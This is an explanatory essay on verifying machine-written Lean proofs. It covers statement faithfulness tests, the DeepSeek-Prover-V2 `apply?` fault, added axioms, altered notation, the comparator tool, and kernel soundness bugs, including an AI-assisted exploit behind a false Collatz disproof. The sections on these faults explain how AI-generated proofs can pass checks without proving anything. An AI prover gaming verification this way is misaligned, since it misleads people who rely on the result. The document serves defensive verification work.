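A reviewer has to test a definition by its consequences, because the definition itself is neither true nor false. The most useful tests include facts that a wrong definition would contradict. If someone has mistakenly stated a theorem about even numbers over ℝ, a reviewer can still prove that 4 is even but can't prove that 3 is not even.

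Rute suggests going further and proving theorems that only the right definition can satisfy. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier Lean project, did this for its definitions. For example, the real numbers are the only complete ordered field, up to a change of names, so anyone who proves that a construction is a complete ordered field doesn't need to know how the construction works. Rute adds that an AI system could write the proofs, so people would only have to read the test theorems.

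The Formal Conjectures collection relies heavily on such tests. Of its 7,559 statements, 2,144 are sanity checks and another 608 state basic facts about new definitions. About 98% of both groups have proofs. These tests catch the edge cases that somebody thought of.

Later theorems can test an earlier one without anyone thinking of edge cases. *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) applies this idea to 2,206 problems from five Lean repositories. A model receives an English description of an existing theorem and writes its own Lean version. The researchers replace the original with this version and recompile the later theorems that depend on it, 41 on average. The model passes only if all of them still compile. Suppose the task is to prove that a + b = b + a and the model proves a + b = a + b instead. Lean accepts the proof, but a later proof that uses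 the theorem to swap two terms no longer compiles.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. Lean accepted 80.3% of its answers on their own, but only 38.9% passed the test. GPT-5-nano had the highest acceptance rate, 88.7%, but fewer than half of its accepted answers passed the test.

Kim and colleagues rightly call a pass evidence of correctness and not a guarantee, since the later theorems may never use the part that is wrong. But they are too harsh in counting every failure as an error of meaning. A model that writes b + a = a + b has stated commutativity correctly, but a later proof can break if it rewrites from left to right or supplies the arguments in a different order. The team had to tell the models each theorem's name because a new name would have broken every later proof that used it. Since a correct statement can fail the test, the true share of correct answers is probably higher than 38.9%.

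The method also needs later theorems that depend on the statement being tested, and benchmark exercises rarely have any. Kim and colleagues found only 12 suitable problems in existing evaluation benchmarks. The main theorem of a new project usually has no dependents either, though the definitions it uses may have many.

### Writing the statement twice

A second formalization can expose a mistake in the first if the two turn out not to be equivalent. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the zeta function ζ(s), which equals 1 + 2⁻ˢ + 3⁻ˢ + … when the complex number s has real part greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to every other s except 1, where it becomes infinite. The usual statement is that every zero of ζ other than −2, −4, −6, … has real part 1/2.

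Another version could avoid the extension by using the alternating series

*η(s) = 1 − 2⁻ˢ + 3⁻ˢ − 4⁻ˢ + …*,

which converges whenever the real part of s is positive. It would say that every zero of η with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Wherever both functions make sense, η(s) = (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ)ζ(s), and the factor in brackets is zero only when s has real part 1. In the strip between 0 and 1, η and ζ therefore have the same zeros. All the zeros of ζ outside the list −2, −4, −6, … lie in that strip, so the two versions are equivalent. A proof of this in Lean would test a formal definition of the extended zeta function against a plain series.

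A reviewer learns something from a proof that two statements are equivalent only if it does not rely on a proof of either statement. Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, so anyone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can show in one line that it is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. Any two false statements are also equivalent. Automatic equivalence checkers such as BEq need a trusted reference statement, and Kim and colleagues consider a full proof of equivalence generally out of reach for complicated theories.

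### What readers find

Somebody still has to compare the Lean statement with the English one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how much of that work a language model could do. They collected 92 problems, mostly from reports and corrections of known errors, and asked GPT-5.2 six questions about each, one for every kind of error in their classification, which gave 552 judgements. GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the real errors (its recall), but only 24% of its flags were right (its precision). Overall, 54.6% of its judgements were correct. These figures imply that it raised about 320 flags, of which about 77 were right, and missed about 8 errors.

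A reviewer who follows up every flag therefore checks about four for each real error. Without the model, the reviewer would answer all 552 questions, or about six and a half for each error. The model cuts the number of checks by 42% but misses 9% of the errors. The saving is smaller for a reviewer who rereads a whole problem once it has one flag, because the average problem has 3.5.

GPT-5.2's flags would be less reliable in an ordinary collection, where real errors are rarer. About 15% of the 552 judgements concerned a real error, and the model raised a false alarm on about half of the rest. If it behaved the same way in a collection where only 2% of judgements concerned a real error, about one flag in 29 would be right. It also scored 0.54 for wrong definitions but only 0.15 for mistranslations, on a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1.

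GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones probably do better. Language models also caught errors in the *Annals* statements that expert reviewers had missed. They seem most useful for checking statements again after experts have reviewed them. If a model finds no errors, that is only weak evidence that the statement is correct.

Formal Conjectures uses nearly all of these tests. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every submission, and language models compare it with its source. AlphaProof checks for errors before the maintainers accept a submission. Provers then regularly try both to prove and to disprove the statements in the collection. When one succeeds, someone inspects the result and usually finds that the statement was wrong.

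One such success was Erdős Problem 124, which Boris Alexeev proved with Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic. Accounts of the statement differ. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle exploited a version weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until the proof turned out to be trivial. *Formal Conjectures* mentions only an unintended extra hypothesis, which the proof did not use. Both accounts could be true, because the same easy proof works without the extra hypothesis. In either case, a surprisingly short proof of an open problem is a good reason to reread the statement.

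By the paper's count, the project has corrected 291 misformalized statements, while Browning and colleagues reported 511, so the two papers must count corrections differently. The later audit of the fixed set of 100 is more useful than either total. It found at least 14 unfaithful statements: four that were unprovable, three that were weaker than intended, and seven that differed slightly but were at least as hard. That is a lot for a collection with expert review, and it suggests that readers should check such a statement before relying on it for an important claim.

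### Why no test settles the question

Every test described above compares a formal statement with something a person or program has written down, but the intended claim may not be written down in full. For instance, attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 led mathematicians to change its English statement. The original question asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. It needed several extra conditions, including that k is greater than 3 and not a power of 2. No test of the Lean statement could have supplied those conditions unless someone first decided what Erdős meant.

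Two formalizations of a theorem can be equivalent and both wrong, because two people can misread a sentence in the same way or rely on the same unsuitable definition. A proof that their statements are equivalent would not reveal the shared mistake.

Most statements use definitions from a standard library, which thousands of other proofs have already tested indirectly. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. If a central definition were wrong, somebody would probably have failed to prove a familiar fact about it. Loeffler and Stoll's project, for example, stated the Riemann hypothesis and also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a classical result about the same family of functions. Rute therefore suggests tracing a statement's definitions back to ones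 that are widely used and have many theorems about them.

This is persuasive for familiar definitions in familiar settings, but a new statement can use an old definition where nobody has tested it. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, a documentation page for Formal Conjectures, gives an example. The extended Riemann hypothesis concerns Dedekind zeta functions, which play the role of ζ for larger number systems. Mathlib defines them only by an infinite series and does not extend them to other values of s. Where the series does not converge absolutely, Mathlib's infinite sum returns 0, so the Mathlib function has a zero at s = 3/4. The real part of that zero is not 1/2, which makes the obvious formal statement of the hypothesis provably false. The definition still works for theorems about the region where the series converges. Google DeepMind left the extended hypothesis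 out until Mathlib has a suitable definition.

### Large machine-written proofs

A reader of a large machine-written project first has to find out which theorem the code proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates in his Xena post that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the file's main theorem was the conjecture.

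Next, as Pollack pointed out, the reader has to check every new definition that the theorem's statement depends on. Rute proposes collecting the main theorem and these definitions in a small template project, without the proofs, and inspecting it by hand. A tool can then confirm that the full project proves the same statement. The inspection was easy for the strong prime number theorem, which the AI system Gauss had proved in September 2025, because the theorem's statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib.

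Other statements need far more. The Xena post describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that rests on over 10,000 lines of new code. It also discusses the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, where the file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from a library written by AI systems. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including definitions of most of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

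Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable up to a point. In its usual form, the theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a proof would not expose an extra entry, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove, so somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines.

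### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this approach came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that both the statement and the proof were correct.

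They could certify the statement so quickly because Alpöge had not written it. He proved a two-line proposition that was already in Mathlib. The proposition is that any complex number s at which Mathlib's function `riemannZeta` is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or equals −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. Since n starts at 0, −2(n + 1) gives exactly −2, −4, −6, …, the zeros the hypothesis is supposed to exclude. The proposition also excludes s = 1, where the actual zeta function is infinite but Mathlib's function must still have a value.

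The reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Mathlib's construction is technical, but the reader can skip it by relying on two of the library's theorems. One shows that the function equals the series 1 + 2⁻ˢ + 3⁻ˢ + … when s has real part greater than 1, and the other shows that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex plane without the point 1 has both properties, by a standard result of complex analysis. Mathlib's choice of a value at 1 doesn't matter, because the statement excludes that point.

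The Lean and Mathlib communities report that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement, though they do not name the experts or describe the review. They then put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two tools, one of them comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the compiled Mathlib files that the proof used with the official ones. All 8,322 were identical, so nobody had changed the meaning of `riemannZeta` in the proof's copy.

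A reader who cared only about the Riemann hypothesis therefore had to understand almost none of the 17 million lines. The one line that mattered names the theorem and gives its statement as Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`. Alpöge also proved four other theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the relatives of ζ used in Dirichlet's theorem. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the project, identifies two files that contain the whole claim. One defines the four additional propositions, and the other proves all five by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files.

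Sutherland exported the five statements with everything they depend on, down to Lean's basic definitions. The export has 51,692 declarations, about 3.5% of the 1,468,418 in the full proof. Few people would want to read even that many, and the argument for trusting them is the one about well-used library definitions. That argument is much stronger here than for the sporadic groups, because the definitions existed before the proof and number theorists had already used them to prove other theorems.

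On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the five statements in this version are identical to the originals. The new proof needed new machine checks, but nobody had to review the statements again.

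## Making sure the checked proof is a proof of that statement

A correct formal statement helps only if the kernel has checked a proof of that statement. Even if the kernel is sound, Lean can drop a theorem without an error message, a proof can depend on an axiom that somebody added, or code elsewhere in the project can change what the symbols in the statement mean.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

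In spring 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced proofs that compiled without errors although the kernel had never received the theorems. On 30 April, Jiang (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on Lean's public chat, that the model had set a record by solving 49 problems on PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from a North American undergraduate competition. The next day, Wang Jingting noticed that both sample proofs in an appendix to DeepSeek's paper used the tactic `apply?` and otherwise proved nothing of substance. Rute agreed that something looked wrong, since the proof he read ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

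The tactic `apply?` lists library theorems that might apply to the current goal. If none of them finishes the goal, the tactic closes it with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so that the user can carry on. Lean normally warns that a theorem uses `sorry`. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the model, said that version's harness relied on such warnings and that the new version's harness probably did too. DeepSeek was using Lean 4.9.0, which was almost a year old, and on that version the warning did not appear.

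Users of the chat found three affected solutions. Two were the sample proofs for Putnam problems A4 from 2005 and B4 from 2007, both from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model. The third was for a problem in miniF2F's validation set that asks for a proof that if n non-negative real numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. The claim is true, and the Lean statement expresses it. The model tried to use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but wrote `apply?` where it should have proved that inequality. The inequality was false as written, because the model had expressed an m-th root as the power 1/m, and Lean rounded 1/m down to 0 for every m above 1.

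Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the silence to an interaction between two errors. When Lean finds an error in a proof, it reports the error and fills the gap with a `sorry` that it marks as synthetic. Later messages that involve a synthetic `sorry` are usually side effects of the first error, so Lean hides them. This works only if every tactic that creates a synthetic `sorry` has already reported an error, but `apply?` created one without reporting anything.

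The proofs also contained an error involving universes, the levels into which Lean sorts types to avoid paradoxes such as a type of all types. The model's proofs brought in a universe level that the theorem's statement did not mention. In the Putnam solutions, it came from `Cardinal.toNat`, a function on cardinal numbers that was unrelated to the problem. Lean detected the error but hid the message because it involved the synthetic `sorry`. The error still stopped Lean before it could add the theorem to the environment and issue the usual warning, so the file compiled cleanly even though the theorem did not exist.

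Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, classed this as a user-interface bug. It was not a soundness bug, because Lean had never stored the theorem, so nobody could use it to prove anything else. It was still a false verification for anyone reading DeepSeek's results, so it counts towards the error rate c.

Most of the usual checks missed it. On Lean 4.9.0, the editor, the build command `lake build` and lean4checker reported no errors. But printing the theorem's axioms failed, because Lean had no theorem of that name. An autograder that Rob Lewis had written for students' homework, which compares a submission with the teacher's reference file, also caught the problem and reported that the declaration was missing.

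Lean 4.13.0 had already removed the form of the fault that DeepSeek's model used, apparently without anyone having noticed the fault. That version checks universe levels later, so Lean stores the theorem and warns about the `sorry`. On 3 May, Zhu found a variant that still worked on the current version. Morrison announced a repair two days later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.20.0 (2025-06-02)* (2025) describes the repair, which makes `apply?` leave an ordinary `sorry` that does not hide other messages.

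The faulty proof had little effect on the miniF2F score. DeepSeek had published solutions to 217 of the 244 test problems and 222 of the 244 validation problems. One user reported that the other 438 solutions all passed an axiom check on Lean 4.9.0. Removing the faulty one lowers the validation score from 91.0% to 90.6% and leaves the test score at 88.9%. PutnamBench was a greater worry. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, asked DeepSeek to recheck everything, because its paper described the use of `Cardinal.toNat` as common in the smaller model's proofs. Zhu suspected that all of these proofs had the same fault.

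The mathematician Patrick Massot mainly blamed DeepSeek's harness, which never confirmed that the kernel had accepted the theorem, but Rute argued that Lean had to supply a robust, easy-to-use grading tool, or people would not use one. Massot was right about the immediate cause. Rute had the better case about what to do next, because even a careful team that built the project and ran lean4checker on it would have been fooled.

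People first noticed the problem by reading the proofs. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) tested whether language models could do the same. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, working without Lean, both picked out the `apply?` line in the miniF2F proof. They also rejected a valid proof of another problem because they could not follow its tactics. Both models are old, but the experiment shows why a model's reading is better used to choose proofs for closer inspection than to accept or reject them.

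### Added axioms and altered notation

A proof can also rely on an axiom it should not use. If a file declares the target theorem as an axiom, a prover can complete the proof by citing it. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since the theorem follows from the axioms in the file. Rute recalled in Jiang's thread that his earlier work on a prover called Graph2Tac had run into an axiom asserting False that nobody had thought to check for.

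Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that harnesses forbid axioms in problem files and in everything those files import. This is a sensible default but too strict for some collections. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) pointed out that some CombiBench problems use axioms in their formal statements, and proposed a tool that reports which axioms each theorem depends on so that the reader can decide which to allow.

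Altered notation is harder to spot. Rute made the plus sign between natural numbers stand for multiplication and proved a theorem that reads 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel had checked a correct proof that 1 × 0 = 0. The file compiled, lean4checker passed it, the list of axioms was clean, and Lean displayed the finished theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

Nobody would believe that particular theorem, but if the same change were in an imported file and the theorem were a plausible inequality about sums, a reader could study the statement for a long time without seeing anything wrong. The difference is visible in the core term.

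### Four levels of checking

The Lean Language Reference for Lean 4.37 distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones before recommending a check. An honest proof may contain mistakes or run into bugs in tactics, but its author is trying to produce a valid proof. A malicious proof is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The label reflects the risk that a model could stumble on a fault by trying many proofs and keeping whatever passes.

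For everyday work with honest collaborators, it is enough to look for the blue double ticks beside the theorem, or to run `lake build` on the file and see no errors or warnings. This shows that Lean processed the statement without errors and that the kernel accepted a proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. It catches unfinished proofs and accidental bugs in tactics. The user still has to trust that the imported libraries state their theorems correctly and add no unsound axioms.

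Warnings are still unreliable even in versions where `apply?` has been fixed. Wieser (2025), in *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, gave an example from October 2025 in which two theorems each contained a `sorry`, but Lean warned about only the first when a setting for parallel processing was off.

The ticks also appear when a theorem depends on an unfinished lemma. To detect this, the user writes `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name, and Lean lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other results. Only three names should appear:

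- `propext`, which makes two propositions equal if each implies the other;
- `Quot.sound`, which makes equivalent elements equal once a type has been divided into classes;
- `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any non-empty type.

The name `sorryAx` means that something is unfinished, and a name containing `_native` means that the proof uses native evaluation. Any other name is an axiom that someone declared.

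Printing the axioms is suited to finding accidental gaps in a proof. It is less suited to catching deliberate cheating, because Lean code can change what the command prints, as Niels Voss warned in Rute's thread. The command has also had bugs. While investigating DeepSeek's proofs, Zhu found that Lean 4.19.0 could report no axioms for a theorem that contained a `sorry`, though Lean did raise an error, so a build would have failed. A user who both built the code and printed the axioms would have caught this fault and the one in Lean 4.9.0, but only because a different check happened to work each time.

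lean4checker guards against theorems that enter the environment without passing through the kernel. The user builds the project and then runs `lean4checker --fresh` on the file that contains the theorem. The tool replays the compiled declarations, which Lean stores in files with the ending `.olean`. It catches bugs in Lean's handling of parallel proofs and imports, as well as code that deliberately stores an unchecked theorem.

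This is a good routine check for a project whose authors are mostly trustworthy, and the manual recommends running it automatically to deter simple attacks. It assumes that the `.olean` files are well formed, that building the project did not compromise the computer, and that nobody changed how Lean interprets the statement. It also has no list of the theorems that should be there, so if Lean has deleted one, lean4checker replays the rest and finds no errors.

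Unlike lean4checker, Comparator uses a trusted copy of the statement. The manual recommends Comparator whenever a proof may be malicious. The table shows which faults each check catches on its own.

| Fault | Clean build | Printed axioms | lean4checker | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished step in the theorem itself | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unfinished step in an imported result | No | Yes | No | Yes |
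| Added axiom | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Theorem stored without a kernel check | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Theorem missing, as in Lean 4.9.0 | No | Yes, as an unknown name | No | Yes |
| Altered notation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Formal statement wrong from the start | No | No | No | No |

### How comparator works

Lean users had built tools of this kind before there was an official one. Besides Lewis's autograder, there was SafeVerify, which takes two compiled files, one with the target statements and one with the submitted proofs. It replays the submission through the kernel, compares the statements and allows only the three standard axioms. Its author, GasStationManager, ran it on Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions, and all passed except 11 that used native evaluation. SafeVerify leaves it to the user to compile the submission safely, which matters because compiling a Lean file can run any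 program in it.

In May 2025, Rute called for an officially supported tool and wanted Lean's developers to treat any failure of it as seriously as a kernel bug. Henrik Böving wrote one at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. In *FRO's new verifier*, Rute (2025) asked him how it worked.

Comparator takes two files. The challenge file contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The person who wants the answer writes this file, and has to trust everything it imports. The solution file comes from the prover, and Böving assumed that it might be "arbitrarily evil". *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes the process:

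1. The user lists the theorems to check and the axioms that their proofs may use.
2. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox. Code in them can read the disk but can write to almost nothing except the project's build folder.
3. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled results in a simple data format. Comparator never loads the `.olean` files itself, because Lean follows the memory addresses in them without checking, and a forged file could take control of the process.
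4. Comparator finds each listed theorem in both exports. The two statements must be identical, and so must every definition that they depend on, directly or indirectly.
5. It checks that the solution's proofs use only the permitted axioms.
6. It sends the solution's declarations through the kernel, including those from Mathlib, and accepts the solution if the kernel does.

The fourth step catches altered notation. In Rute's example, the challenge would use ordinary addition and the solution would use multiplication, so the two terms would differ even though both appear on screen as 1 + 0 = 0. Because the comparison is literal, a solution that proves an equivalent statement in different words also fails. This is inconvenient for an honest user, but it means nobody has to decide which statements count as equivalent.

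Lean's kernel gives special treatment to certain basic declarations in the core library. Comparator, as Böving first described it, would not have caught a solution that tampered with one of these if the challenge did not mention it. Böving thought such an attack unlikely. According to the current documentation, comparator always compares these declarations, whether or not the statement uses them.

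Comparator has become easier to use. The June 2026 edition of the Lean Language Reference describes it as a separate tool that worked with the official kernel and one independent kernel. It is now available as the command `lake comparator`. The option `--paranoid`, which the manual says to use for any potentially malicious proof, runs several of the five kernels that come with Lean.

Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers is an example of how to arrange the files. It accepts a solution only if it passes comparator. In the leaderboard's repository, *lean eval*, provers write their proofs in their own submission files. The challenge, the settings and a short file that connects the submitted proof to the required theorem are trusted files, which provers are told not to edit.

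### Would comparator have caught the missing theorem?

Comparator can detect the `apply?` fault, because the fault was in the elaborator and comparator examines what the elaborator has produced. With DeepSeek's proofs on Lean 4.9.0, the solution's export would have contained no theorem with the required name, so the fourth step would have failed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that comparator does not address the fault because it "operated below the tactic layer", but comparator also works below that layer.

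Rute's list of known tricks included a nearly identical case, in which Lean is made to crash so that it never stores the theorem. Asked about this, Böving answered that comparator reads the compiled solution, "so if something is not in there we also don't believe it". In Lean 4.13.0 and later, the theorem would be present but would depend on `sorryAx`, and the fifth step would reject it.

Morrison's test of the autograder supports the same conclusion. Given a minimal version of the faulty proof, the autograder reported a missing declaration on Lean 4.9.0 and a proof containing `sorry` on Lean 4.15.0. This evidence about comparator is indirect, because comparator is newer than both Lean versions, but the two tools make the same comparison. The audit is wrong on this point unless it means only that comparator does not repair Lean. Someone who only compiled the file on Lean 4.9.0 would still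 have seen no error.

### What the user still has to get right

According to the manual, after comparator accepts a proof, a user still has to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, comparator's own code works, the sandbox is secure, and no single bug affects every kernel in use. The Lean Language Reference records kernel bugs that survived the export and could affect comparator too. Comparator's documentation also gives a longer launch command that guards against a known weakness in the sandboxing program until a Linux update fixes it.

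The user must also not have compiled the solution beforehand, because its code could have rewritten the challenge. In a thread that Grechuk started, Rute said in December 2025 that this rule guarded against hacking too sophisticated for the AI of the time, and that comparator was still the best available check even for someone who broke the rule. A year later, the limits of AI in 2025 are a poor reason to take the risk. A user can follow the rule by running each check on a clean machine with a fresh copy of the challenge.

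Speed is a bigger obstacle for people who train provers. In October 2025, comparator took about 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof of an Erdős problem, mostly because of its many precautions. Böving guessed that a training run would need an answer in a second or less. Jannis Limperg explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while the checker works. One way to save time is to treat theorems from a trusted copy of Mathlib as permitted axioms, so that the kernel doesn't have to recheck their proofs. Böving did not want a fast mode in the official tool, because "it passed comparator" would then mean different things at different times. Rute's compromise was to use a fast checker in training and the slow one for any result that matters.

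Some challenges ask the prover to supply a definition as well as a proof, and comparator cannot check whether the definition is a fair answer. For example, if the task is to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a prover could give the hypothesis itself as its answer, and comparator would accept it. A prover could fill the blank in miniF2F-v2 in much the same way, by restating the question. The documentation therefore requires every such definition to be checked further, by a person if necessary.

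Many proofs come without a challenge file. Böving called it "an easy trap" to generate one automatically from the prover's own project, since the method depends on a statement that the prover did not control. Rute suggested that someone restate the theorem independently, using only trusted definitions, and then use the submitted project to prove the new version. This proof should fail if the submitted theorem has a different meaning.

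## Bugs inside proof kernels and what a second kernel catches

Comparator's last step is to check the solution with a kernel. If that kernel has a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept an invalid proof, a solution can pass every step and still be wrong. The worst soundness bugs let someone prove False, a contradiction, which makes it possible to prove any statement in a challenge file, as well as its negation.

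A kernel is small compared with the rest of a proof assistant, but besides matching each step against a list of rules, Lean's kernel works out the induction principle for every new type, decides whether two expressions are equal once computed, and does arithmetic on very large numbers. Most of the Lean faults described below were in the code for these last three tasks.

### A search in March 2026

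In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with hints from experts, to look for proofs of False. He found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. He also found two in nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, a Lean kernel written in Lean itself.

These counts can't be used to rank the systems, because the model had better hints for some systems than for others, and a better hint leaves less searching to do. The zero for Lean's official kernel means only that this model found nothing with the hints it had. By the end of August, people using newer models had found several ways to make the same kernel accept False.

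One old nanoda bug was in how it checked recursors. Lean needs a recursor for every type that a user defines, as the rule for defining functions on that type and proving things about it by induction. On the natural numbers, the recursor builds a function from its value at 0 and a way of getting from its value at n to its value at n + 1. An exported Lean proof contains the recursor's computation rules. A checker should derive these rules again from the definition of the type and compare the two versions, but nanoda compared the imported rules with themselves, so it accepted any rules.

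Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, part of a public test collection for Lean kernels, preserves a proof of False that relied on this mistake. The file includes a false rule for recursion on the natural numbers, under which a function's value at n + 1 is always its value at 0. Nanoda's built-in arithmetic on specific numbers, such as 7, was correct, and the proof derived a contradiction from the conflict between that arithmetic and the false rule. Nanoda now rejects the file.

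Ordinary use would never have revealed this bug, because Lean exports correct rules for proofs written in good faith, and comparing correct rules with themselves gives the right answer. A kernel with this bug can therefore check hundreds of thousands of real theorems without a mistake and still accept a proof of False from a hand-written export file.

### Eight repairs in a month

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness faults in the kernel or the software close to it. Patrick Hulin found the first, issue 14484, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It involved free variables, which are temporary names Lean uses while working inside an expression. They have no meaning outside that expression, so a finished definition must not contain any. The kernel checked this for theorems and ordinary definitions but not for opaque declarations, whose contents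 other code cannot unfold. The fix adds the missing check.

Exploiting the bug required a metaprogram, code that runs inside Lean while Lean compiles a file and can pass expressions straight to the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Comparator was safe because it checks exported data in a separate process.

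The number of bugs therefore matters less than how many survive export. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) marks whether each kernel bug fixed in that release does. Two of them could fool comparator if it used only the official kernel. One was behind a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and in the other, the kernel did not account for the possibility that a type might turn out to be a proposition. At least two of the three faults that Lean's developers fixed later in August also survived export.

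### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry` and added no axioms. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False that did not involve the Collatz procedure, and reported the bug as issue 14576. Lean's developers posted a repair an hour later, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. The new release, Lean 4.32.2, is also dated 28 July. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness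 bug #14576* quotes most of this history from an account by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean.

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. For instance, a tree could be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the new type, tree, appears inside another type, list. To check it, Lean's kernel replaces "list of trees" with a new auxiliary type and then treats the definition like any other.

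Some types have a parameter that their members never use. For example, a type of labelled lists might have the label as part of the type's name, though no list stores it. If the definition of a tree used labelled lists, the label disappeared when the kernel built the auxiliary type. The kernel checked only the auxiliary type, so it would accept a definition whose label broke the rules of Lean's type system. Someone could derive False from such a definition.

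Lean's logic was sound, but the kernel's code was missing a check that the logic requires. The elaborator rejects bad labels, so only a metaprogram that bypassed it could trigger the bug.

The repair makes the kernel check these parameters too. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* describes a smaller gap that remained after the repair. The kernel could still accept an expression that had the right type but was not the parameter that belonged in that position. Nobody is known to have derived False from this, and Lean's kernel has rejected definitions with this mismatch since 21 August.

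### Why comparator and nanoda accepted it

Comparator's other safeguards could not detect the problem. The theorem could match a trusted statement exactly, since it did state that the conjecture is false, and it used no forbidden axiom. The export reproduced the bad definition faithfully, and comparator then passed it to a kernel with the same bug as the one that had first accepted it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the bug worked even through comparator.

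Users could add nanoda as a second kernel, and it did check the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped. But the expression in that position exploited an unrelated nanoda bug. The expression was a projection, which extracts one component of a structured value, such as the first coordinate of a point. A projection names the type of structure it applies to, but nanoda did not check that the value belonged to that type, so the expression got through both kernels.

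Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, or about 21 July. Anyone who updated nanoda before checking Kumar's proof on 25 July would have seen the proof fail.

Lean4lean would not have caught the bug, although researchers have proved parts of it correct. Its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code and lacked the same check.

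### Was it deliberate?

Kumar's proof was built to exploit a bug, and it contains things nobody would write while trying to reason about the Collatz procedure. It used a metaprogram to reach a part of the kernel that normal Lean code cannot reach, and it filled the unchecked position with exactly the kind of expression that the old nanoda accepted. According to the public vulnerability record in Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), parts of the file served only to defeat the kernel's caching.

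It is less clear whether Kumar or the model had the idea. According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes, Kumar believed the timing of the proof, so soon after the nanoda report, was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the report. This uncertainty makes sense only if the model supplied the nanoda part of the exploit, since Kumar would know what he had read. Breitner suggested that the two discoveries came close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

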